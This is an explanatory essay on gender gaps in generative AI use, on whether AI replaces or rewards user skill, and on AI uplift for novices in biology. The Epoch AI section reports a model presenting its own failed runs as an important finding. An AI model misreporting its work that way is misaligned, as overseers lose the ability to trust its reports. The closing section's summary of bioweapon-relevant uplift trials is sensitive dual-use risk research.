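Offering men and women the same AI tools does not guarantee them the same access. In one version of the abstract of *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) write that the gender gap remains when access is "equalized", and in another they write "improved". "Improved" describes the experiments better, because a woman who shares her phone, buys data out of a smaller income or spends her evenings on housework has less chance to take up the offer. TIME reports that the researchers thought equal access might shrink the gap but was unlikely to close it.

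Women were 24.6 percent less likely than men to use AI in the 16 studies the paper first pooled, about twice the gap in the experiments. Kenyan Facebook users differ in many ways from the American professionals, Danish workers and scientists in the 16 studies, so this comparison doesn't show that the equal offer halved the gap. The experiments also date from 2024 or earlier, when far fewer people had tried a chatbot.

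### Why ChatGPT's users look balanced

Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that men made up as much as 80 percent of ChatGPT's users just after its launch. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that among users whose names it could classify, 37 percent had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52 percent did in July 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the share was still over half in early 2026.

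OpenAI doesn't collect its users' gender, so it infers gender from names and leaves out names that aren't typically masculine or feminine. Axios notes that this can show broad trends but isn't an accurate measure. The figures also leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which means they probably under-represent business and technical uses, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). If men do more of that work, OpenAI's users as a whole are less balanced than the figures suggest.

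A global total can also hide large gender gaps within countries. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia are among the countries where users with feminine names are furthest ahead. Users with masculine names are furthest ahead in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali.

A US survey supports OpenAI's finding. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women said in February 2026 that they used chatbots, compared with 39 and 28 percent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. The same share of men and women, 44 percent, used ChatGPT, but more men than women used Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude. Adding up the traffic to ten tools will therefore show a gap that data on ChatGPT alone will not.

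### Trying AI and relying on it

*Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), a report from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, compares what Americans say about their use of AI with records of what people do online. In its survey of more than 5,000 adults, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI. In records of desktop browsing, the difference in ever having used AI was not statistically significant. But among people who used AI, men spent 4.6 percent of their browsing time on AI tools and women 2.9 percent. At 20 hours of browsing a week, that would be about 55 minutes for men and 35 for women.

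The survey and the browsing records may disagree because men exaggerate. International Business Times UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026) reports that men in the Shorenstein research were more likely than women to claim to know of AI figures who don't exist. People who overstate their knowledge of AI may also overstate their use of it. However, the browsing records leave out phones, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so the records are better evidence that the gap in ever trying AI is modest than that it has disappeared.

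How much people use AI probably matters more than whether they have tried it. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026. Eight percent of workers accounted for half of all the hours that workers said AI saved them. Men were more likely than women to report saving at least an hour a week.

| Measure (United States, 2026) | Men | Women | Women's shortfall as a share of men's figure |
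|---|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT | 44% | 44% | None |
| Use any chatbot | 50% | 47% | 6% |
| Use a chatbot daily | 27% | 20% | 26% |
| Use Gemini | 29% | 20% | 31% |
| Use Claude | 9% | 4% | 56% |
| Workers who save at least an hour a week with AI | 38% | 27% | 29% |
| Share of AI users' browsing time spent on AI | 4.6% | 2.9% | 37% |

The first five rows come from Pew, the sixth from Lazer and colleagues, and the last from the Shorenstein Center. The gap is small in whether people have ever used a chatbot, but much larger in regular use and in how much time people say they save.

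### Knowledge and confidence

If women use AI less because they know less about it, the UNESCO argument about skills would carry over to AI. *The gen AI gender gap* (Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), seems to provide the strongest evidence for this. It uses a February 2024 survey of 890 American heads of household, in which 50 percent of the men and 37 percent of the women had used generative AI in the past year. After the researchers controlled for income, education, age and other characteristics, women were still 10.4 percentage points less likely to have used it. When they also controlled for self-rated knowledge of AI, the gap fell to half a point. By their calculation, self-rated knowledge accounted for about three quarters of the gap that they could explain.

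Aldasoro and colleagues caution that this may not be cause and effect, because people also learn about AI by using it. Suppose everyone who tries a chatbot then rates their knowledge as 5 out of 7, and everyone else rates theirs as 2. Comparing women and men with the same rating would then compare users with users and non-users with non-users, so the gap would vanish regardless of why more men had started using chatbots.

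People's ratings of their own AI knowledge may also measure confidence, as self-ratings did for the internet. Men rated their knowledge at 3.4 on average and women at 2.7, but International Business Times UK reports that the Shorenstein survey found a relatively small gap in factual understanding of AI.

Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, surveyed 595 students at a leading Norwegian business school between November 2023 and April 2024 and tested how well they could write prompts, the instructions a user gives a chatbot. Men succeeded 34 percent more often than women, so there was a difference in skill. Men were also more likely to say they kept trying when the AI didn't give them the answer they wanted (71 percent, compared with 55 percent of women).

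Lack of skill can't easily explain who used AI, though. Among students in the top fifth by admission grade, women succeeded at the prompting task 46 percent of the time and men 39 percent, yet these women used AI only about half as much as the men. Women with lower grades used it as much as men with similar grades. Only 328 students gave a valid grade, so the top fifth had roughly 65 people and the women's lead in prompting may be chance, but the women who used AI least relative to men were clearly not the worst at it.

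### Training and employers

Employers can limit AI use at work by banning it or by giving staff no reason to think it is welcome. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports a survey of 18,000 workers in Denmark, conducted about a year after ChatGPT's release. They worked in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, such as teaching, accounting and software development. Almost all had heard of ChatGPT, and 41 percent had used it for work. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have done so than men in the same occupation. The gap was 12 points between women and men who had similar tasks in the same workplace.

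Among workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but didn't plan to use it for that task, 42 percent said they needed training and 36 percent said their employer restricted its use. Women faced such obstacles more often than men, especially the need for training. It is surprising that so many people said they needed training, since using ChatGPT only requires typing a question. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some may just have been reluctant to try it. Among workers who had already used ChatGPT, only 13 percent still said they needed training. For those who hadn't, trying it once might have helped as much as a course, and GSMA's finding about women repeating an activity on their phones also suggests this.

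Humlum and Vestergaard's next survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers and asked more about employers. Their paper *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) compared workplaces by what the employer had done about AI.

| Employer's approach | Have used chatbots at work | Use them daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | About 40% | About 7% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

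*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, adds that employers' efforts narrowed the gaps in use between demographic groups. In 2026, AI use still differed widely between workplaces. *The uneven transition* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of Danish employees, found that two in three of those whose manager actively encouraged AI used it every day, while three in five of those without such encouragement never used it. Only one in four employees had been offered any training.

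These comparisons probably overstate what employers can achieve. A marketing agency is more likely than a bank to encourage AI, and would have more users even if it didn't. Managers may also encourage the people who already seem keen. The same problem affects the finding by Lazer and colleagues that 83 percent of AI users with formal training saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of those without. The Chhattisgarh study avoids this problem because researchers decided at random which women to invite to the phone lesson.

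Employers could be causing part of the gender gap in AI use if they support men more. The Shorenstein Center found that employed women were less likely than employed men to report access to AI training or mentorship, or encouragement to use AI at work. Some of this may reflect the jobs they do. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of workers in 35 European countries in 2024, compared people within the same broad occupations and found that men were 7.5 percentage points more likely than women to use AI in the occupations where it was most relevant. The study also cites later research that found smaller gaps by late 2025, so women may have started later without falling behind permanently.

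### What a ban does

Carvajal and colleagues also ran an experiment on permission, asking the Norwegian students whether they would use AI for schoolwork. They told some students to imagine a course that explicitly allowed it and others to imagine one that banned it.

| Policy | Men who would use AI | Women who would use AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 87.3% | 82.8% | 4.5 points |
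| Banned | 66.7% | 45.6% | 21.1 points |

The ban applied equally to women and men, but it opened a large gap between them because they responded differently. Two thirds of the men said they would ignore it, and the women with the best grades were the ones who planned to obey.

The students were answering a hypothetical question, and they attended one highly selective school where people used AI more than at most Norwegian institutions. But the same thing could happen in workplaces. If a company bans chatbots and more women than men obey the ban, more men will save time and gain practice. A survey would then show that women use AI less and have less experience with it, and an employer might wrongly conclude that women need training.

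Even an unclear rule could have some of this effect, since a cautious person may assume that AI isn't allowed unless told otherwise. In the Ipsos survey, half of Danish employees said their employer had no clear expectations about how they should use AI.

### Trust and expected benefit

In most surveys, women are more negative about AI than men are. In the Pew Research Center survey, 17 percent of women expected AI to affect them personally for the better over the next 20 years and 33 percent for the worse, while men were about evenly split. In the BIS working paper, women and men were equally worried about data breaches, but women had less trust than men in AI relative to humans, above all in medicine.

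Distrust seems to be a separate reason from lack of skill for not using AI, since it can stop people who are good with technology. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) compared many combinations of attitudes and abilities. It found the widest gender gap in frequent personal use, 48.9 percentage points, among people with high digital literacy who saw AI as a risk to mental health. Because this was the largest of many gaps, its size is probably partly due to chance.

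It is less clear whether women expect less benefit from AI. Pew found that 35 percent of American men and 25 percent of women thought chatbots helped their productivity, but people who use AI more have more chance to benefit from it. Among the Danish workers, men and women gave similar estimates for their own occupations. Men thought ChatGPT could halve the time needed for 38 percent of tasks and women thought it could do so for 37 percent, though women were less certain.

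Humlum and Vestergaard also tested whether expecting a benefit leads workers to use ChatGPT more. They showed a random group of workers experts' estimates of how much time it could save in their jobs. The estimates changed these workers' beliefs for at least two weeks, but the workers used ChatGPT no more than the others did in that time. Two weeks is short, and a stronger message might work better. But learning that AI saves time won't help much if people lack permission to use it or don't know where to start.

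Besides the time AI saves, people consider how others will judge them for using it. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in which people judged the same AI-assisted CV under a man's or a woman's name, and were twice as likely to doubt the woman's competence. A woman who expects this reaction has a good reason to avoid AI, or at least not to mention using it. Yet when Carvajal and colleagues asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to rate invented job candidates, skill with AI raised the ratings of women with top grades by 7.6 percent and had no effect on men's. The two results are compatible, because managers may value AI skills on a CV and still think less of a woman who let AI write it.

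Using AI less can also be sensible. Humlum and Vestergaard found that women's plans to use ChatGPT tracked their expected time savings slightly more closely than men's did. Some of men's extra use may therefore be in tasks where AI helps little, and women who don't use it for those tasks lose little. The women in Malawi who spent $70 on stock or food may have made a similar judgement about smartphones.

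### Paid accounts and free offers

The Norwegian gap was proportionally much wider for paid accounts. 76 percent of male students and 61 percent of female students used AI at least occasionally, but 23.3 percent of the men and 10.7 percent of the women paid for it. Tuition at the school is free, and its male and female students probably have similar budgets, so men were more likely to think a subscription was worth the money. Carvajal and colleagues found that the best predictors of who paid were students' enjoyment of AI, their persistence, their belief that it would improve their grades, and how much they thought other students used it.

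A free year of a paid plan, like the one OpenAI offered in India, removes only the price. More women might still take it up, since some people who wouldn't pay for a plan would use a free one. To learn from such an offer, OpenAI would have to compare how many women and men accepted it, how often they used it, and how many stayed when they had to pay.

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT use has grown fastest, relative to its starting level, in countries with low levels of human development, where it says its free and Go plans offer cheap access. Fast growth is easy from a very small base, and some of these countries have among the largest gaps between men and women. Low prices may be bringing in many new users, though not equally among women and men.

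### Skill, willingness or permission

Lack of skill is probably no longer a large cause of the gender gap in simple uses of AI in rich countries, if it ever was. The share of American women who used chatbots rose by 19 points in two years, while the share of men rose by 11. Women could not have closed most of the gap so fast if they had needed the kind of schooling that many women in rural India lacked. The price of a basic chatbot can't explain much of the change either, because ChatGPT was already free in 2024. More likely, chatbots had become familiar and useful enough that more women chose to use them.

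Older people may be an exception. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that in Italy, women aged 18 to 34 were 5 percentage points less likely than men to use generative AI, while the gap among people over 65 was 17.3 points. Earlier experience with other language technologies was the strongest predictor of use, so some older women may find chatbots harder to start using because they lack that experience.

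At work, the evidence suggests that AI use depends less on skill than on permission, encouragement and people's willingness to go ahead without them. The Norwegian experiment is the strongest evidence because it changed only the rule. Allowing AI raised the share of women who planned to use it by 37 percentage points and the share of men by 21. Where a company or university bans AI, lifting the ban would therefore probably do more for women than a course in writing prompts. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that fewer than half of American workers use generative AI within most occupations and tasks, so there are large differences in use between people who do very similar work. Where AI is already allowed, managers could encourage those who hold back, but some may lack the time. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, argue that housework and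 care leave women less time to learn to use AI.

In countries such as Pakistan and Bangladesh, access to a phone limits women's use of AI before skill does. A free chatbot is of little use to a woman who has no phone or has to ask her husband for his. Men in both countries are far more likely than women to own a phone that can go online, and both are among the countries where ChatGPT's users are most heavily male.

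## Whether AI replaces users' skill or rewards it

Many of the women in the rural Indian study needed their husbands to dial for them because a phone does not teach its owner to read. AI, by contrast, can do part of the skilled work itself. Someone who writes badly can get a decent letter from a chatbot, and next year's chatbot will write a better one even if the user has learned nothing.

To the extent that AI works like this, better models ease the shortage of skill as well as access, and the comparison with phones fails. But AI might be most useful to people who already know what they are doing. Better models would then leave unskilled people further behind, and skill would matter even more than it did for phones.

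### Two simple models

Suppose that AI substitutes for skill, so that a person succeeds at a task when their skill plus the AI's capability at least equals the task's difficulty. If the difficulty is 10 and the AI's capability is 4, a person needs a skill of at least 6. If capability rises to 7, they need only 3. Among 100 people whose skill ranges evenly from 0 to 10, 40 could do the task with the weaker AI and 70 can do it with the stronger one. The 40 who already could gain nothing, and the 30 least skilled still can't do it. If capability reaches 10, everyone can do the task regardless of skill.

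Now suppose instead that AI complements skill, and that output is skill multiplied by capability.

| AI capability | Output of a user with skill 2 | Output of a user with skill 6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 7 | 14 | 42 | 28 |

Both users produce 75 percent more with the stronger AI, so the skilled user still produces three times as much as the other, but the absolute gap between them grows from 16 to 28 units. An extra point of skill now adds 7 units of output instead of 4, so better AI strengthens the case for training. Under substitution, by contrast, someone three points short of the threshold can either take a course or wait for a better model.

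Researchers can tell whether AI complements or substitutes for skill by comparing users' percentage gains. If AI complements skill in this simple way, everyone gains by the same percentage, but if it substitutes for skill, the less skilled gain and the most skilled gain little. A result for one task may not hold for harder ones. At difficulty 14, the same rise in capability lowers the skill needed from 10 to 7, so only people who were already quite skilled become able to do the task. AI could therefore help beginners most with routine letters and lawyers most with difficult contracts, while substituting for skill in both.

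### Where beginners gained most

The best evidence that AI replaces users' skill comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells software to small American businesses. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The assistant's developer had trained it further on past support chats, giving extra weight to the best agents' chats.

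The agents got the assistant at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The company had a limited budget for it, and each agent first had to attend a three-hour session run by one of only two trainers. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet, allowing for each agent's earlier productivity.

Agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average when they had the assistant. The least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and became slightly worse at solving problems and satisfying customers. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems (14 percent, compared with about 10 percent on the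 most common ones), perhaps because agents had little practice with them but the assistant still had enough examples to learn from.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passed on the best agents' methods to everyone else. The best agents had little to gain from seeing their own methods, and the assistant's suggestions may have distracted them or led them to send an adequate reply instead of thinking of a better one.

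Managers chose who got the assistant first, which could have biased the comparison, but the main result held when the researchers allowed for this. It's less clear how far the result extends beyond the company. All the agents could do the job without AI. The assistant was trained on thousands of conversations about the same products, and it gave no suggestions on topics where it had too few examples. A member of the public asking a chatbot about a tenancy dispute has none of these advantages.

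GPT-3 is also very old by now. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that newer AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but did not detectably reduce how often customers had to try again. There too, the evidence suggests AI can disrupt the best agents' work.

### Where skilled people gained most

Running a small business involves more open-ended problems, usually with no archive of correct answers. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes the Kenyan trial in which women asked an AI mentor for advice less often than men did. The researchers gave the mentor, which ran on GPT-4, to a randomly chosen group of business owners.

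The published version of the paper reports no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the mentor, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which advice they followed.

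Neither of the simple models allows for this, because in both of them better AI never makes anyone worse off. Both leave out users' judgement. Suppose that half of an AI's suggestions would raise an owner's profits by 20 percent and the other half would cut them by 20 percent. An owner who picks a good suggestion eight times out of ten gains 12 percent on average, while one who picks a good suggestion only three times out of ten loses 8 percent. If a later model made only good suggestions, both owners would gain 20 percent and their judgement would no longer matter. The Kenyan result may therefore not hold for current models, which presumably give better advice than GPT-4 did in 2023.

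Programmers also gained unequally. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognize AI-written functions in the programming language Python and applied it to more than 30 million commits, or saved changes to code, on the website GitHub. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers 160,097 developers and estimates that AI raised their code output by 3.6 percent. Corvinus University, where Wachs works, reports that experienced developers made 6.2 percent more commits and that AI had no meaningful effect on less experienced ones.

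Beginners fell behind even though they used AI more. According to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for experienced programmers. Women and men used it about equally. If a survey had measured only use, beginners would have seemed to benefit most.

| Work | AI studied | Outcome | Less skilled | More skilled |
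|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Assistant built on GPT-3, 2020–21 | Problems solved per hour | 36% higher | No significant change |
| Small businesses in Kenya | Mentor built on GPT-4 | Revenues and profits | Nearly 10% lower | Perhaps over 15% higher |
| Programming | Various tools, to the end of 2024 | Commits | No meaningful change | 6.2% higher |

The Kenyan trial is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the programming study, because the researchers assigned the mentor at random, whereas the programmers chose when to use AI. Commits are also a crude measure of what a programmer achieves. A beginner who used AI to write a better program in the same number of commits would appear to have gained nothing.

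These results probably differ partly because some users find out sooner than others that the AI was wrong. A support agent who sends a bad reply often sees the customer's reaction within minutes, but a shopkeeper who follows bad pricing advice may not find out for months, and even then may blame something else. The support assistant was also trained on the work of the company's best agents, while the Kenyan mentor presumably had much less information about each owner's customers and competitors.

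### Whether practice with AI improves results

Skill with AI itself could also matter. In about a million Claude conversations from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was still about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, so it probably isn't just that experienced users brought easier tasks. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for other factors, such as country and choice of model.

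This is only weak evidence that people get better with practice. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. Early users may also have had more technical skill from the start, and Anthropic points out that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. Suppose half of newcomers succeed in 70 percent of their conversations and the other half in 60 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If everyone in the second half quits within six months, the remaining users succeed 5 percentage points more often than newcomers, although nobody has learned anything. Following the same people over time would help separate learning from dropping out.

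Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) estimates how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt people write to Claude and each reply they get. The two estimates were closely related, with a correlation of 0.87, and replies were on average about a year more advanced than prompts. The task can affect both estimates. A request for help with a thesis contains academic language and needs an academic reply, whoever makes it, while a request for a recipe needs neither. The correlation therefore doesn't show that educated users get better answers, and it is weak evidence about whether someone would get a better result by writing a more sophisticated prompt.

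The exceptions may be more informative. Replies were 1.7 years more advanced than prompts when people asked for apps or websites and 2.6 years more advanced when they asked for images and graphics, but there was almost no difference for blog posts and academic papers. The larger gaps are a rough sign that people can describe in plain language something they could not have made themselves. For writing meant for an audience, they seem to bring their own draft or source material more often.

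### Operating the tool

Whether AI replaces skill also depends on which skill. AI has not reduced the need for operating skill, subject knowledge and judgement equally.

AI has probably helped most by making computers easier to operate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says its 2026 model can install and test software, fill in online forms and fix problems on the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI uses a computer, the model scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who has never installed a program may therefore count as unskilled in official surveys but still be able to get one installed by telling an AI what they want.

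People also need less skill in managing a conversation with AI. In Anthropic's data, people who get a blog post from Claude typically go through 13 rounds of messages in a chat, but write only one prompt in Claude Code, an agent designed mainly for programming. Claude Code sessions use the most capable models more often, but even in sessions with the same model, Claude Code users left more decisions to the AI. People who choose Claude Code are probably more technical than most and may write better instructions, so a beginner might not get as good a post from one prompt.

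A course on wording prompts could therefore become outdated quickly, as a course on one phone's menus would. The prompting test on which Norwegian men outscored women used chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and the same technique may not help with an agent that asks about whatever is unclear.

### Knowing the subject

AI can supply a lot of knowledge about a subject, as it did for the new support agents, but the user still has to notice what matters and tell the AI. The best support agents asked customers more questions before they suggested a solution, because a customer's first description is often not enough to identify the problem. Similarly, someone with a rash might not think to tell a chatbot about a new medicine. A good chatbot will ask, but in many kinds of work it would have to know the local situation to ask the right question.

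In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying Claude users about how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to records of how they used Claude. People with at least 15 years of work experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, people most often mentioned judgement and understanding of the situation. The most experienced were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

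Experienced workers may have harder jobs, or they may notice mistakes that beginners miss. They also have an interest in believing that their experience is hard to replace. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because each person described their own job. Asking beginners and experts to assess the same piece of AI work would be a better test.

How people use AI for well-paid work suggests that their own contribution still matters. In work conversations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per reply on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. If AI were simply replacing users' skill in this work, they should have had less to do.

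### Judging the result

Judgement is the hardest of these skills to hand over to AI, because a user who can't recognize a good result also can't tell whether the AI has produced one. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave leading models some of its regular work, such as planning research and designing charts, and graded them on what it would expect of an employee. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. If an employee had handed in the same work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision in every case.

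Some of the mistakes would have been easy to miss. In one pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who had run such experiments would probably have suspected the settings, but a newcomer could have published the result. Poor design was easier to see, as when Fable 5.1 produced a chart crowded with information despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

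In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of standard test results, so a high score on such tests does not mean that a model's work can be used without checking.

These tasks come from a single research organization with high standards, and most people ask AI for much simpler things. AI is also meeting those standards on more tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Its staff could decide to do so because they knew what an acceptable chart looked like. Once experts have tested a model on a task, non-experts can rely on their verdict.

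Without such a test, the skill a user needs depends on how easily they can see a mistake. Anyone can tell whether an app opens or a form has gone through, but far fewer people can tell whether a contract leaves out an important clause. Many of the people Hargittai tested never found a comparison of the candidates' views on abortion. A chatbot would now produce one in seconds, but the user would still have to know whether it was accurate. For tasks like this, AI reduces the skill needed to get an answer much more than the skill needed to know whether to trust it, so judgement can become the main limit even as the total skill required falls.

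UNESCO's case for training would then apply to AI in a different form. A short lesson in using a chatbot may help people get started, but it won't teach them to find errors in a budget or a medical summary. That takes knowledge of the subject, which people usually acquire over years of school and work.

### Whether people still learn

If AI does the work that used to teach people a subject, fewer of them may learn to judge its results. The support study contains some evidence against this. The assistant occasionally stopped working, and when it did, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The benefit grew with the time they had spent using it, which suggests that they had learned from its advice and weren't just copying it. Agents who had often ignored the advice showed no such improvement. The failures were rare, so these estimates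 are imprecise, and the chats that came in during them may have been unusual.

Those agents read each suggestion, decided whether to send it and saw how the customer reacted. Someone who gives an AI agent one instruction and collects the finished product an hour later sees much less of the work. In Anthropic's survey, 68 percent of people said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. But people can feel that they are learning while they lose the ability to work without AI, and Anthropic acknowledges that its data can't rule this out. Testing people without AI after they have used it for months would be more convincing than asking them whether they learned.

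Experts may lose skill as well. The best support agents followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, even though the quality of their chats had declined slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign that the assistant was getting worse during the study, but they warn that it learns from these agents' conversations. If the best agents stop working out their own answers, later versions may have less to learn from when customers bring new problems.

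## How much skill harmful use still requires

AI can also supply skill to people who want to do harm, and how much skill they still need depends on the harm. Making a biological weapon takes the most, breaking into computers takes less than it used to, and making a fake nude picture of a real person takes almost none. Price, permission and skill limit harmful uses as they limit useful ones. A biological weapon also requires special materials, and every harmful use requires intent, which most people lack.

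### Know-how that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability if one generation of designers retired without training another.

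Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that policymakers underestimate how hard biological weapons are to acquire because they reason from nuclear weapons, for which the main obstacle is getting scarce materials, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. For biological weapons, the larger obstacle is knowledge, and even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents doesn't easily carry over to making weapons. Since the 1980s, people have predicted that successive new technologies would let untrained groups make such weapons, but past weapons programmes struggled mainly with know-how, fitting the stages of the work together and running the organization.

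Revill and Jefferson accept that tacit knowledge matters but argue that information technology has already eroded part of it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, go further and argue that assessments of AI's dangers are wrong to assume that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. The disagreement is largely about whether written instructions, pictures and answers to questions can replace practice, which researchers can test on harmless laboratory work.

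### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The tasks modelled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Nobody told the participants how to do the tasks, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

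| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and since the researchers compared several tasks, that result could be due to chance. Other results also favoured AI. People who had it grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of uncertainty from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

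Only nine people succeeded at the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. With so few successes, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

An invented example shows how a useful amount of help from AI could go unnoticed. Suppose a novice must complete three tasks and has a 40 percent chance at each. The chance of completing all three is 6.4 percent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If AI raises the chance at each task to 50 percent, the overall chance almost doubles to 12.5 percent, though seven in eight novices would still fail. In groups of about 80 people, about ten would finish instead of five, a difference that is hard to distinguish from luck.

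The firmer finding is that about 95 percent of the participants with AI didn't finish. Price, materials and permission weren't holding them back, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and used versions of the models without the usual safety classifiers. Some might have finished with more than eight weeks, but within that time their main limit was skill.

Among other things, they lacked judgement. For the DNA work, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies, and people with AI asked for materials sooner than people without it but were right no more often. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Those who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells than those who used it least.

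Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. But more than half of the people without AI managed it. This supports Revill and Jefferson, at least for that skill, though video seems to have greatly reduced the need for a teacher before AI arrived.

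The trial may understate what novices can do now, because AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025 and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. But it could also overstate their abilities, since the researchers split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, and nobody had to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

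### The same models on computer-based tasks

Novices did far better with AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

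A ratio like this doesn't show how good the novices became, since a rise from 5 to 21 percent and one from 20 to 83 percent are both about fourfold. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests. Even so, the lower end of the uncertainty range was 2.63, so the effect was almost certainly large.

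Zhang and colleagues used much the same generation of models as the laboratory trial, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better AI can't explain why their novices gained so much more. The laboratory trial counted people who finished a whole series of tasks, which is a harder standard than accuracy on separate questions, but the physical work is probably the main reason for the difference. According to a University of Cambridge discussion of biological threats, AI may help more at some stages than at others, designs still need repeated testing in the real world, and the move from computer to laboratory remains a "pinch point".

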